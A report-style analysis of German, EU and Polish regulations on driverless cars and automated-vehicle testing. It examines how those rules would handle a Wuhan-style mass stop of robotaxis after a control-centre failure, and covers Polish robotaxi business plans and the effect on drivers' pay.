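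The local authority can suspend its approval when the roads are temporarily unsuitable, for example, but the ordinance does not let it do so for a temporary fault in the control centre. If it is no longer certain that somebody can switch off the cars or release manoeuvres, the authority must revoke the approval altogether, even if engineers might repair the fault in a week. In practice the authority could temporarily ban the cars from carrying passengers, or leave the suspension to the KBA. Challenging a revocation in court does not delay it, so the operator cannot keep its cars running in the meantime.

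### Cars on test permits

Germany has different rules for tests. A company needs a permit from the KBA, normally for no more than four years at first, and can extend it by two years at a time. A technical supervisor must be on site and watch the driverless system constantly, and somebody there must be able to override it.

In return, the KBA can exempt test cars from the technical requirements of section 1e, including the duty to stop when the link breaks. The risk is limited because somebody on site can take over. But a test fleet that has run for two years without blocking a road provides little evidence of how the same cars would behave with nobody on site.

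### Remote driving

A separate ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025), covers remotely driven cars. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. It does not change the rules for driverless cars, so a robotaxi company that wanted remote drivers to free its stuck cars would probably have to satisfy both sets of rules.

Its treatment of the data link is much more exact. The link must have backups. The time that a picture takes from the car's camera to the driver's screen, plus the time a command takes to travel back, should not exceed 0.2 seconds. If it does, the driver has to slow down so that the car covers no more ground during the delay than it would have covered in 0.2 seconds:

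adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 seconds ÷ actual delay

At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.78 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds, before the driver can influence it. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 40 km/h to keep that distance the same. If the delay persists, the calculation starts again from the new speed, giving 32 km/h and then about 26. A gradually overloaded network would therefore slow the cars step by step, which would give other drivers more warning than a sudden stop.

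If the connection breaks completely, the car must detect this itself and reach a minimal risk condition without endangering others. The system that does this may be simpler than the automated driving system of a Level 3 car. Remote driving may resume only after somebody has identified and removed the cause, although a person who gets into the car can drive it away before then. The side window must show an emergency telephone number, which would also have helped the police in Wuhan.

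A remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time, which limits the size of a mass failure. If the link breaks, ten drivers can have no more than ten cars in motion. The same rule makes recovering a stranded fleet by remote driving slow. If ten drivers needed five minutes for each car, they would take 50 minutes to move 100 robotaxis, and they could not start until the connection was restored.

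German rules require remote drivers and their equipment to be in Germany, so Baidu could not copy its Wuhan arrangement by having staff in China steer cars through Munich. But the ordinance for driverless cars does not list this condition among its requirements for technical supervision. It may therefore allow a supervisor abroad to switch off cars and approve manoeuvres, although that supervisor could stop more cars at once than any remote driver.

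Operators must also have independent researchers study the effects of remote driving on traffic and on the drivers. They must submit annual interim reports and a final report 36 months after a car's registration. This should produce good evidence about remote driving in general, but it would be a poor way to flag outages quickly, since one in February might first appear in a report the following January.

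### EU approval and its limit on numbers

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out uniform procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, it covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves in suitable car parks. Robotaxis belong to the first group.

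The EU regulation's annex of performance requirements has separate headings for driving after a failure, the minimal risk manoeuvre and condition, functional and operational safety, and cybersecurity and software updates. A car approved under the regulation must therefore handle failures and bring itself to a safe state, as in Germany. *EU ADS Type Approval* (2026), an online guide to the regulation, lists data recording and the monitoring of vehicles in use as further things approval authorities expect.

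These are all type-approval rules, so they naturally focus on a single vehicle design. An approval authority can examine how a car of that design behaves when it loses contact. But it does not assess the particular streets where the cars will drive, and it does not know whether ten or a thousand of them will depend on the same server. The people who approve the local service have to consider those questions.

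The EU does limit the number of Level 4 cars, but for another reason. Manufacturers can so far get approval only for a small series, at most 1,500 cars a year in the EU. In 2022, a member of the European Parliament asked why, and Commissioner Thierry Breton answered that the technical challenges were still great and that companies had tested only a few prototypes worldwide. He said small series would let the EU gain experience quickly and develop rules for larger ones by July 2024. The industry expected low numbers for two or three years.

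The limit was still in place after that date, when the German parliament's researchers finished their paper in May 2026. They found that studies and companies identified the lack of internationally harmonised rules as the greatest obstacle to introducing such cars widely. The limit therefore has critics who want it removed, and its defenders might be tempted to cite the Wuhan outage.

It would be a poor argument, because the limit offers little protection against a mass stop. It applies to new cars per year across the EU, so a manufacturer could send all 1,500 to a single city, more than the largest estimate of Baidu's fleet in Wuhan. After three years it could have 4,500 there. A limit on how many cars may depend on one server or control centre would be far more useful and could apply to manufacturers of any size.

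The European Commission's amendment of 3 March, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), began to relax the limit. According to *EU ADS Type Approval*, the change covers only automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself with nobody inside. This is a cautious start, because a server failure that stopped 100 cars in a multi-storey car park would inconvenience their owners but wouldn't block ambulances on city streets.

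### Attacks and control from abroad

The rules are stricter about cyberattacks than about ordinary breakdowns. In Germany the manufacturer must prove, throughout the car's development and use, that its electronics and any electronic systems connected to it are secure against attack. Those connected systems would include the operator's servers. The KBA consults the Federal Office for Information Security, and the data link must use current encryption.

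For the details, the ordinance refers to UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity, in whichever version is current. A UN rule therefore already applies to robotaxis in Germany, but it covers threats to the computers and doesn't specify where a car should stop.

The rules cover availability in less detail, although a server failure can leave robotaxis blocking traffic whether a criminal or a careless technician caused it. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires manufacturers to ensure that data transmission is available, genuine and unaltered, but it sets no limit on how often transmission may fail and does not require a second server. The remote-driving ordinance does require backups for the link.

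In Germany, changes to an approved driverless car need the KBA's consent before use. This should catch some faulty updates before they reach the road. But the rule refers to changes to the vehicle, so it may not cover changes to software on the operator's server, where a faulty update could stop every car in the fleet.

Encryption does not prevent a supplier from stopping its fleet under pressure from a foreign government. German cars must react to unauthorised access, but a supplier with the right passwords is authorised, so its stop command could arrive over a secure link.

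The rule in these ordinances that comes closest to addressing the problem requires remote drivers and their equipment to be in Germany. Lawmakers could extend it to the technical supervision, so that German courts and police could reach the people who can stop a fleet. That would help less if the servers were still abroad or the software updates still came from there.

### The UN regulation

In 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules in Geneva took up a regulation on automated driving systems, which had been in the works since well before the Wuhan outage. The regulation relies on monitoring cars once they are on the road and on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough.

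A safety case could suit the problem of a lost control centre better than a list of tests, which covers only what its writers thought of. A manufacturer making a safety case has to defend the whole system, and an assessor can ask what all the cars share and what happens when it fails. But if the assessor doesn't ask about the server, the manufacturer can present an excellent case for a single car without addressing the rest of the fleet.

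### After Wuhan

Germany amended its ordinance on driverless cars through an act of 12 May 2026, after the outage but apparently not because of it. The government already had a bill on automated driving before parliament, dated 7 January, which aimed to simplify the terms for different levels of automation. Neither the amended ordinance's 18 sections nor its technical requirements for the cars contain a provision on several vehicles failing together.

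The summary that parliament's researchers wrote two weeks later does not mention Wuhan either. It concentrates on what is holding back the market, which is what a member of parliament had asked about. The legal texts thus contain no sign that the German transport ministry, the KBA or the European Commission changed a rule because of the outage. Officials could respond to it without new legislation, for instance by adding conditions to an operating area, so the first signs of a reaction may well appear in individual permits.

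The table compares the German and EU rules on the points that matter most in a Wuhan-type failure.

| Rule | In force since | Duty when the link is lost | Duty to report | Many cars failing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act, sections 1d to 1l | 28 July 2021 | The car stops itself in as safe a place as possible, and the supervisor contacts the passengers | Manufacturer reports tampering at once; keeper supplies data on request | Not addressed |
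| German ordinance on driverless cars | 1 July 2022 | The supervisor examines each stop before releasing the car; cars that endanger traffic must leave the road without delay | Keeper reports changes affecting the approval of the operating area at once | Not addressed, but authorities can add conditions |
| German remote-driving ordinance | 1 December 2025 | The car detects the break and stops itself without endangering others | Yearly research reports; data on request | Not addressed, but each driver may drive only one car at a time |
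| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | 2022 | The car must meet requirements for failures and for reaching a minimal risk condition | Monitoring of vehicles in use | Small-series limit of 1,500 cars a year, which the Commission justified on other grounds |

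## Poland's law on testing automated vehicles on public roads

Poland allows companies to test automated vehicles on public roads but has no rules yet for a commercial robotaxi service. Every test car must serve research and carry a person who can take over the driving. These rules come from an act of 21 November 2025, the Sejm's *o zmianie ustawy* (2025), which took effect on 24 June 2026, twelve weeks after the Wuhan outage. (The Sejm is the lower house of Poland's parliament, and the title means "on amending the act", here chiefly the Road Traffic Act.)

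With somebody in every car, a fault like the one in Wuhan should cause minutes of disruption instead of hours. But the Act does not limit the number of cars, specify what a car must do if it loses its data link, or require a plan for clearing the road.

### How the Act came about

Poland has had rules for testing automated vehicles on public roads since 2018, but few companies used them. Applicants needed a permit from the authority managing traffic on the road where they wanted to test. A route across a city could involve several such authorities, all of which might know little about automated driving. The *Uzasadnienie*, the memorandum explaining the government's bill (Sejm print 1427), cites the "very small number" of permits as evidence that the rules were holding back research, but gives no figure. Companies and research institutes had complained that they could hardly test new technology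 on Polish roads.

The government's main remedy was a single national authority, the Krajowy Koordynator Prac Badawczych (KKPB), or National Research Coordinator. The director of the Motor Transport Institute in Warsaw is the coordinator. The government wanted specialists to judge the applications, and the institute has had a centre for automated and connected vehicles since 2021.

The Sejm passed the government's bill on 26 September 2025, but President Karol Nawrocki vetoed it on 7 November. On the same day a group of MPs tabled most of it again as Sejm print 1985, which became the Act.

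The MPs' memorandum, the Sejm's *Uzasadnienie* (2025), says that they left out the provisions the President had doubts about, but it does not name those provisions. His doubts are unlikely to have concerned the core testing rules, because the vetoed act of 26 September, the Sejm's *o zmianie ustawy* (2025), contains almost the same wording as the final Act, apart from small changes on points such as personal data. The President also submitted a separate bill on automated vehicles on the day of the veto, according to Mikulski's *Presidential Acts* (2026), a comment by a Kraków law firm.

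The MPs were in a hurry mainly because their bill also extended bus licences due to expire at the end of December and introduced electronic permits for international haulage. The Sejm passed it on 21 November, two weeks after the veto, and it appeared in the Journal of Laws on 23 December as item 1843.

The Act is milder than the bill the government had first described:

| Point | Government's bill | Act |
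|---|---|---|
| Police, fire service and traffic authority | Give an opinion before the permit | Receive notice after the permit |
| Extra vehicles | Permit change needed every time | Up to seven on a week's notice |
| Recordings of events on the road | Five years, for collisions and accidents | 12 months, for accidents |
| Effect on traffic that the applicant must rule out | Any hindrance | Serious disruption |
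| Fine for testing without a permit | PLN 200,000 to 450,000 | PLN 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Fine for breaking the permit's conditions | PLN 50,000 to 200,000 | PLN 20,000 to 100,000 |

The first four changes were already in the September act, so the veto did not cause them.

The loss of the prior opinions matters most for a failure like the one in Wuhan. Provincial police and fire commanders would have had to consider whether rescuers could technically deal with an incident involving the test vehicle. They could have used that review to ask how a patrol would open a stuck car and get it off the road. But the safeguard was weak even in the government's version, because a commander who did not answer within seven days was treated as having approved.

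### Applying to the KKPB

The new system started in stages. The Act took effect on 24 June, before there was an application form or a scale of fees. The infrastructure minister supplied both in two regulations dated 25 June, which applied from 30 June. The Minister Infrastruktury's *w sprawie prac badawczych nad pojazdami zautomatyzowanymi lub pojazdami w pełni zautomatyzowanymi* (2026), item 858 in the Journal of Laws, contains the forms and the specifications for the on-board recorder. The Minister Infrastruktury's *w sprawie opłat za wydanie oraz zmianę zezwolenia na prowadzenie prac badawczych* (2026), item 855, sets the fees. New rules on trade plates, the special number plates for test drives, followed on 5 July. Tests with permits from the old system can continue under the old rules until those permits expire.

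Any organisation that does research and development on vehicles, or any company entitled to trade plates, may apply for a permit. A foreign company needs a branch in Poland to get these plates, although the application form also provides for cars registered in another EU country. Tests below Level 3 need no permit.

The applicant states the period, which may be up to three years, and the area, which may cover up to five of Poland's 16 provinces. The form also asks for the roads, the purpose of the tests, the way the applicant will manage them and each vehicle's level of automation. The applicant must attach:

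- proof of third-party insurance for the vehicles
- a hazard analysis and risk assessment under the standard ISO 26262
- a declaration that the tests will not endanger road safety or seriously disrupt traffic
- a statement that every vehicle has gone through simulation and trials on a closed road or track
- a statement or expert opinion that every vehicle meets the basic technical conditions for road traffic
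- a statement that every vehicle has a recorder
- proof of payment

An applicant who lies in its statement about the simulation and track trials can face prosecution. But the Sejm did not specify what the trials must cover, so a company could truthfully sign the statement without having tested how a car behaves when it loses its connection. The government had wanted companies to record the trials and keep the recordings for five years, but the Act omits this requirement, so the KKPB has less to check the statement against.

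ISO 26262 is an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers list what could go wrong and rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily the people involved could keep control. Together, the ratings determine how strictly engineers must guard against the hazard.

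The method suits a failed brake controller better than a failed control centre. The standard covers systems installed in vehicles, so it does not cover the control centre's servers. Engineers can include the lost signal as a fault that the car experiences, but that hazard looks easy to control because a safety driver can take the wheel. Engineers also normally analyse one car at a time, so they can miss a failure of the whole fleet.

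The KKPB can partly correct for this. It must judge whether the analysis is complete and suits the planned tests. It can also ask the applicant for more information, so it could ask what all the cars share and what happens when that fails. It must refuse a permit if documents are missing, or if it concludes that the tests would endanger road safety or seriously disrupt traffic, whatever the applicant has declared. Under general administrative law it has one month to decide, or two in especially complicated cases. Applicants can appeal to the transport minister.

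After granting a permit, the KKPB must publish the test period, area and roads on its website, so residents can find out whether test cars will use their street. The Act does not require the KKPB to publish the number of cars.

The KKPB's position is slightly awkward, because it is part of an institute that has worked to bring automated vehicles to Poland. The Act addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest by barring the KKPB and the staff who handle permits from owning shares in the companies they supervise, working for them or testing automated vehicles themselves. They must sign a declaration every year that they meet these conditions. The institute also keeps most of each fee, but a refused applicant gets 70% back. This gives the institute a small financial incentive to approve applications, though the fees are too low for it to matter much.

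### What a permit costs

The Act caps the fee at PLN 20,000 (just under €5,000) for one province and PLN 40,000 for two to five, but the actual fees are much lower. The Minister of Infrastructure charges PLN 1,000 per province, PLN 250 for each year or part of a year, and PLN 2,500 to 7,000 depending on how many traffic authorities manage the roads. The minister also charges PLN 100 per car, or PLN 150 at Level 5, up to a total of PLN 1,000 for all cars.

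The table shows what this means for a three-year permit for Level 4 cars.

| Cars and area | Provinces | Traffic authorities | Years | Cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cars, one province, up to 10 traffic authorities | PLN 1,000 | PLN 2,500 | PLN 750 | PLN 500 | PLN 4,750 |
| 10 cars, same area | PLN 1,000 | PLN 2,500 | PLN 750 | PLN 1,000 | PLN 5,250 |
| 200 cars, same area | PLN 1,000 | PLN 2,500 | PLN 750 | PLN 1,000 | PLN 5,250 |
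| 200 cars, five provinces, more than 20 traffic authorities | PLN 5,000 | PLN 7,000 | PLN 750 | PLN 1,000 | PLN 13,750 |

The fee does not increase after the tenth Level 4 car. This is sensible if the aim is to attract research, and nobody presented the fee as a safety measure. But the KKPB will receive the same amount for an application for 200 cars as for one for ten, even though it will have much more to examine.

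### Research only

The Act limits test vehicles to research and development and bars their owners from reselling them. A company therefore cannot use a test permit to open a taxi service. Mikulski's comment confirms that Polish law allowed automated vehicles on public roads only for development work.

The reason for the limit was largely fiscal. In the memorandum to Sejm print 1427, the government explains that the limit should stop companies from getting around the excise duty on cars. The Act uses the definition of research and development in the corporate income tax law.

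The rule that a test vehicle may serve only research was designed for the tax office, and it fits robotaxis imperfectly. The testing rules do not mention passengers. A company could probably invite volunteers to ride along as part of an experiment, for instance to study whether people trust the car. Selling rides to the public would be very hard to reconcile with the research-only rule. A free service for selected users, like the first stage of PostBus's project in Switzerland, falls between these two cases, and the KKPB would have to decide whether it is still research.

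### A person on board

The law also requires a person with the right driving licence to be in the vehicle throughout the test. This person must control the car or be able to take control at any moment ("w każdej chwili"), and the law treats them as the driver. The rule applies at every level of automation that needs a permit. A remote driver in a control centre cannot replace the person on board, so Polish law does not allow driverless tests.

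The Act does not clearly require the person to sit behind a steering wheel. Both memoranda mention the driver's seat, but the Act requires only that the person be in the vehicle. It also exempts fully automated vehicles from the usual requirement to give the driver a good view and convenient controls. A company could therefore probably test a shuttle that has no steering wheel, as long as an attendant could take over with another device.

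The Act's table of automation levels is based on SAE International's scale but places an important duty at a different level. In the Polish table, the driver of a Level 4 vehicle need not watch the road but must take over when the system prompts them. SAE's standard classifies a vehicle that needs a driver in this way as Level 3.

This makes little difference during tests, because a person has to be on board anyway. It would become a serious mistake if the Sejm later allowed driverless services for "Level 4" vehicles and relied on the same table. A car could then qualify even if it couldn't bring itself to a safe stop, and nobody would be inside to take over when the car requested it.

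### A hundred stopped cars in Warsaw

Suppose a company is testing 100 cars in Warsaw when its control centre fails and they all stop in traffic. If the person in each car needs two minutes to understand the problem, take over and drive away, the cars are stopped for a total of just over three car-hours. The total was 150 car-hours in the earlier example, which had 100 empty cars and 20 recovery crews.

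This works only if the person can drive the car while the server is down. The Act effectively requires that, because the person must be able to take over at any moment. A car that stayed locked until the control centre released it would break this rule. But the Act does not require anyone to test this before the cars go on the road, so a company might discover the problem only when the server fails.

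The person on board may also intervene too late. If a car brakes to a standstill in the fast lane of an expressway, another vehicle may hit it before that person touches the wheel. An attentive safety driver might notice the braking and override it, but one who has spent months watching the car drive well may react more slowly.

Apart from the rule on the person inside, the Act does little to limit a mass stop. It sets no maximum number of cars. A company with a permit for ten can add seven more without the KKPB's approval if it notifies the KKPB a week in advance. The wording seems to mean seven in total over the life of the permit, but a company might argue that it means seven each time. For larger additions, the company must apply for a change to the permit, which costs at most PLN 3,000.

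The Act does not mention a data link or a control centre, so it has no rule for what a car must do when it loses contact. German law requires a driverless car in that situation to stop in as safe a place as possible. The Polish Act does require "appropriate" cybersecurity and protection against unauthorised access, especially over the internet, but these duties do not cover an ordinary server failure.

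The Act also contains no special duty to clear the road. This gap matters less while there is a person in each car, because that person counts as the driver and has a driver's ordinary duties. If a mechanical fault prevents the car from moving, the company needs a tow truck. The KKPB must notify the police of every permit, but nobody has to tell them how to move the cars.

The KKPB could fill most of these gaps, because each permit sets conditions for the tests. It could let a company start with ten cars and add more after a demonstration in which engineers cut the connection. It could also ask for a telephone number that the police can call at night. A company that broke such a condition would risk a fine of up to PLN 100,000 and the loss of its permit. But the KKPB would have to think of these conditions itself, and a company might challenge one that has no clear basis in the Act.

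A permit can lapse early if the conditions, the purpose of the tests or the risk assessment changes. The government's memorandum gives significant changes to the car's software as an example. On a strict reading, a company would have to return to the KKPB before sending a major update to the whole fleet. But developers change their software constantly, and the Act does not define which changes are significant.

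### Who pays for a collision

In Poland, the holder of an automated vehicle is liable for injuries and property damage that its operation causes, even without being at fault. Collisions between ordinary vehicles are an exception to this kind of liability, because liability between their holders depends on fault. The Act removes the exception for automated vehicles if nobody involved was at fault. Several cars in Wuhan were hit from behind. If a careful driver in Poland ran into a stopped test car on a dark expressway, the driver could claim from the car's holder under this rule.

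Mikulski discusses the same clause as it appeared in the President's bill. The firm considers the first part unnecessary because the Civil Code already covers such vehicles. It also argues that the clause does not answer the hardest question, which is who the holder is. The holder is usually the owner, and for a rented car it should be the person renting it, but one could also argue that it is whoever maintains the system that plans the route and keeps the traffic data up to date.

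That last possibility matters for robotaxis because one company may own the cars, another supply the driving system and a third sell the rides. If the supplier's server stopped the fleet, the owner could be liable to the victims for a fault it could not foresee or repair, and would then have to recover the money from the supplier. For tests the problem is mostly theoretical, since insurance is compulsory and also covers the company running the tests and the person on board.

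### What the KKPB would learn

Every test car must carry a recorder. The Minister of Infrastructure requires it to film the road ahead and behind, the dashboard and the actions of the person on board, at a minimum of 1280 by 720 pixels and 20 frames per second. It must also record the car's spoken messages and the conversation about the test, and keep working if the car loses power.

These recordings would help to explain a mass stop. Outsiders know of only two on-screen messages from the Wuhan outage, and these messages point to different causes. A Polish investigator could compare what the screens of all the cars showed. But the law does not require the recorder to store the quality of the data link or the commands that the car received from outside, so the investigator would depend on the company for those.

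The larger problem is that the recordings may be gone before anybody asks for them. A company may overwrite them after 24 hours unless they show an accident, in which case it must keep them for 12 months and send them to the KKPB. In Polish police terminology, an accident injures or kills somebody, while a collision damages only property. The government had wanted the same duty for collisions. Police in Wuhan reported no injuries, so on a strict reading of the Polish law, a company could have overwritten every recording of a similar outage by the following night, including those of the rear-end collisions.

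The Act sets no deadline for reporting a mass stop without an accident. The company must list incidents and road events in a final report, due within 30 days of the end of the tests or the expiry of the permit. If a fleet stopped in the second month of a three-year permit, the company might not have to report it to the KKPB for almost three years. The KKPB would probably hear sooner from the police or the road authorities. It must also inspect every test at least once, but that inspection could take place before the failure.

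A stopped car may not belong in the final report. Both memoranda define a road event as an accident or collision, and an incident as something that endangers life, health or very valuable property without being connected to a vehicle's movement on the road. A car stopped in the fast lane clearly endangers life, but one that blocks a side street for an hour may fit neither definition.

For each event it lists on the form, the company states how the system and the driver reacted, whether anybody called the emergency services and what the probable cause was. The general part covers the distance and time driven with the automation on, but not the number of times the person on board had to take over. A fleet whose safety drivers had to take over every day could therefore report the same mileage as one whose drivers never did.

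### Stopping a test

After a mass stop, an authority may want to pause tests until it knows the cause. The KKPB can suspend a permit for this purpose only if the company's gross negligence led to an incident and further tests could endanger people or property. An ordinary server failure might not meet that standard, and the KKPB could hardly prove negligence before it knew the cause.

The conditions for revoking a permit are in one respect easier to meet than those for interrupting tests. The KKPB must revoke a permit if the tests led to an incident that endangered life, health or very valuable property because of circumstances that the company could influence. A company can nearly always influence its own servers, so the Act, taken literally, could force the KKPB to end tests permanently in a case where it had no power to interrupt them.

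The company would probably agree to pause testing voluntarily to avoid losing its permit. The KKPB could also add a permit condition requiring the company to stop testing after any failure that affects several cars. This would be clearer and fairer than negotiating a pause after a failure.

### Polish officials and Wuhan

The Act was published in the Journal of Laws more than three months before the Wuhan outage, so it cannot be a response to it. The two ministerial regulations came later, but neither mentions Wuhan. Neither the infrastructure ministry nor the KKPB is on record as citing the outage.

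Officials may have considered the risk without mentioning it. The Act authorises the minister to set out only the forms, the fees and the requirements for the recorder, so a limit on the number of cars or a rule on lost connections would have exceeded the minister's powers. Officials may also have thought the risk less urgent because a person would be on board, which would be reasonable for the tests themselves.

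Still, the minister could have used the forms to ask where the control centre is, how many cars depend on it and how often they lost contact. The application form already goes beyond the Act's list by including a description of the systems under test, and the Act's list of contents for the final report is expressly open-ended. Answers to these questions would have given Poland its own evidence on the problem before it has to decide about cars with nobody inside.

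## Polish robotaxi plans and debate in 2026

No company could lawfully sell driverless taxi rides in Poland in 2026. The Act that took effect on 24 June allows tests of automated vehicles on public roads only for research, and only with a person on board who can take over. In the spring, the Warsaw daily Rzeczpospolita had reported that the first autonomous taxis could appear in the country before the end of the year. Under the Act, they could appear only as test cars with somebody inside and no paying passengers.

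Krzysztof Urban, a managing director at Lyft, the American owner of the taxi app FREENOW, still spoke of Polish robotaxis as a future prospect in WP Finanse's interview *Czy taksówkarze znikną?* ("Will taxi drivers disappear?"), published on 5 December 2026. He had not yet ridden in a robotaxi and planned to try one on a visit to a city that had them.

### Eternis, Uber, Bolt and Lyft

Eternis, which supplies cars to drivers on the Uber and Bolt apps, is the Polish company that has come forward by name. Rzeczpospolita's *Robotaksówki ruszają na podbój Europy. Taksówkarze szykują się na wojnę z maszynami* (22 August 2026) lists it among the apps' main fleet partners that have declared an interest in driverless technology. Eternis is also the most likely source of the spring forecast.

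Eternis publishes different figures for its size. Its Polish site advertises 18,253 drivers in more than 40 cities, but also says it does the accounts for over 8,000. The group's international site lists more than 12,000 drivers and couriers. The largest figure may include everyone who ever signed up. Even the smallest would make Eternis a substantial business with staff and cars in most large Polish cities.

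Eternis would still need a partner to supply the driving system. Its group website lists electric cars, some of them Teslas, a driver app and a 24-hour support team, but no automated driving. Eternis could run a fleet in Warsaw with a partner's driving system, as Verne does in Zagreb with Pony.ai's. In an outage like the one in Wuhan, a local fleet company's staff could reach stopped cars quickly, but whether they could move the cars would depend on what the supplier let them do without its servers.

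The testing rules suit such a company badly. A car rental business normally recovers part of the price of its cars by selling them after a few years, but the Act forbids the resale of test vehicles. It also forbids charging fares, so the test cars would earn nothing. Eternis would probably leave the permit application to a developer or a research institute and wait for a law that allowed a commercial service.

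The apps' own plans are larger and vaguer. When Uber opened its Zagreb service in August, it promised to name further European markets before the end of the year. Piotr Grabiec, who reported this in *Uber bez kierowcy już w Europie. Jest plan na kolejne rynki* (Spider's Web, 2026), speculated that Poland might be one of them, but Uber had named no country.

In September, the Estonian ride-hailing company Bolt set a target of at least 25,000 robotaxis across Europe, according to Spider's Web's *Wsiadasz do Bolta, a tam nie ma kierowcy. Nowa rzeczywistość w Europie* (2026). In May, the EU's small-series limit still allowed only 1,500 cars a year per approved model. At that rate, putting all 25,000 in the EU would take almost 17 years with one model and a little over three with five. The target makes sense only if Bolt expects the EU to lift the limit, uses many different models or puts a large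 part of the fleet outside the EU.

### Could tests start in September?

Wróblewski (2026) reported on the business site Forsal on 2 July that the first test cars could be on Polish roads in September (*Samochody bez kierowców wyjadą na polskie drogi. Prawo już na to pozwala*). The permit timetable allowed for this. Companies could apply for test permits from 30 June, and the KKPB, which grants them, has at most two months to decide. A company that applied on the first day should have had an answer by the end of August.

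Wróblewski also wrote that the Motor Transport Institute, whose director is the KKPB, would observe the test vehicles' every move. However, the Act requires only one inspection of each test and lets companies overwrite most recordings after a day.

The government's original bill, as published by the Sejm, required the KKPB to keep registers of incidents and of the companies' reports, and to report to the transport minister by 31 January each year on the previous year. On that timetable, the first report would be due in January 2027. The bill also required the KKPB to cooperate with the authorities that supervise tests in other countries. This could prove to be its most useful duty, because a driving system that comes to Warsaw will probably have driven elsewhere first, and a foreign authority may know how it behaved when it lost its connection.

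The rules on test areas would let one company test in every Polish city where a robotaxi business is likely to be profitable. Five cities have at least the 500,000 inhabitants that Skogsmo and Beiker's interviewees thought necessary: Warsaw, Kraków, Wrocław, Łódź and Poznań. Each is in a different province, and a single permit could cover up to five provinces.

### From a test permit to a paid ride

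Poland could not copy even the cautious first stage of the Zagreb service, in which Uber passengers pay for rides in a car with a licensed operator at the wheel. A Polish test car would also have somebody on board, but the research-only rule prevents it from charging fares.

"Autonomous taxi" can also mean a car with less automation. If a taxi driver watched the road while an approved Level 2 system steered, the company would need no test permit, because the driver would still be driving and the car would legally be an ordinary taxi.

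A paid service with nobody at the wheel would need several things that Poland lacks or has only in part:

| Requirement | What Poland has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An approved car | EU approval for small series | Approval of the model the operator wants to use |
| Permission to drive outside research | Testing rules only | An act on driverless operation |
| Liability | The vehicle's holder pays, even without fault | Clarity about who the holder is |
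| Permission to carry passengers for money | Taxi rules that assume a human driver | A licence that fits a service without drivers |
| Suitable streets | Permits that name the roads for tests | Approval of an area for regular service |

Approving the car is the easiest part. EU approval is valid in every member state, so a model approved in Germany would not need a second examination in Poland. But this approval does not oblige Poland to let the car drive without a person inside. The Sejm would have to pass another act to allow that.

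Such an act would have to settle the questions that the testing law could leave open because test cars always have somebody on board. It would need to specify who supervises the cars from outside and where a car must go when it loses contact with that person. It should also align the Polish definition of Level 4 with SAE's. The German rules could serve as a model for most of this, although they do not cover a hundred cars stopping at once either.

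The infrastructure ministry's project on the automation of road transport, which included opinion surveys between 2019 and 2021, led experts to recommend new testing rules and rules that would let automated traffic develop on Polish roads. The Act of November 2025 introduced only the testing rules.

Under the existing law, which keeps a driver in every vehicle, companies could apply for permits seven months after the Sejm's final vote. If the Sejm passed a law on driverless services in January 2027, the same pace would allow the first applications in August. But that law would be harder to write, and the authorities would still have to examine the cars and the streets after companies applied. A paid driverless service in Poland before 2028 therefore looks unlikely.

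#### Who holds the car, and who holds the licence

Liability gets more complicated when a fleet is run as a business. *Pojazdy autonomiczne* (March 2026), a report by the Polish leasing company EFL, notes that automated vehicles have already been in fatal accidents. A leasing company might well own the robotaxis in a Polish fleet, in which case four firms could be involved with one car: the lessor that owns it, Eternis or a competitor that runs it, the developer that controls the software and the app company that sells the ride.

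That would make it even harder to answer the law firm Mikulski's question of who counts as the holder, and a collision victim should not have to litigate that question first. The simplest remedy would be to make one company liable to victims and let the four divide the cost among themselves.

Taxi licensing has a different problem, since it depends on whether the driver is trustworthy. In June 2026 the government was still planning to tighten that requirement by making foreign taxi drivers prove that they have no criminal record in their country of origin, according to Interia's *Ministerstwo szykuje zmiany w przepisach. Chodzi o zasady przewozu osób*. An undated letter from the Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, the infrastructure ministry, describes a similar duty for drivers from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, who would need a sworn translation of their certificate.

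These checks protect passengers from the driver. A robotaxi has no driver, but control-centre employees can see the passenger through a camera, talk to them and perhaps keep the car from leaving. A robotaxi licence could apply the same checks to these employees. It could also require the company to answer emergency calls within a set time, which would have helped the passenger in Wuhan who needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service.

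### What would happen to drivers' pay

Urban expects robotaxis and human drivers to work side by side. In the interview with WP Finanse, Urban said robotaxis would form the base of the network, running day and night and taking the trips that drivers find unattractive. Drivers could then choose the hours when demand and fares are highest. Urban thinks passengers will benefit mainly from finding a car more easily, since taxi prices in Poland are already good.

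The interviewer, Adam Sieńko, objected that many drivers accept low fares on quiet days because they make up for them on weekend nights and at big events. If robotaxis also cover driver shortages at those times, he argued, the price multipliers that drivers depend on will shrink. Urban conceded that the multipliers might be lower. Asked whether average hourly pay would fall, Urban pointed to peaks in demand that the companies cannot fully meet today and to a Polish market that has grown by about 10% a year.

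An example with invented numbers shows how Urban and Sieńko could both be right. A driver works 40 hours a week, 10 of them at peak times. Robotaxis then lower the driver's takings by PLN 10 an hour, in both ordinary and peak hours.

| | Ordinary hours | Peak hours | Weekly takings | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before robotaxis | 30 at PLN 40 | 10 at PLN 80 | PLN 2,000 | PLN 50 |
| Afterwards, same hours | 30 at PLN 30 | 10 at PLN 70 | PLN 1,600 | PLN 40 |
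| Afterwards, peak hours only | None | 10 at PLN 70 | PLN 700 | PLN 70 |

In this example, a driver who follows Urban's advice earns 40% more per hour but 65% less per week. This could be an improvement for a student who drives on Saturday nights. Somebody who supports a family by driving would need almost 29 peak hours a week to get back to PLN 2,000, but there are only ten.

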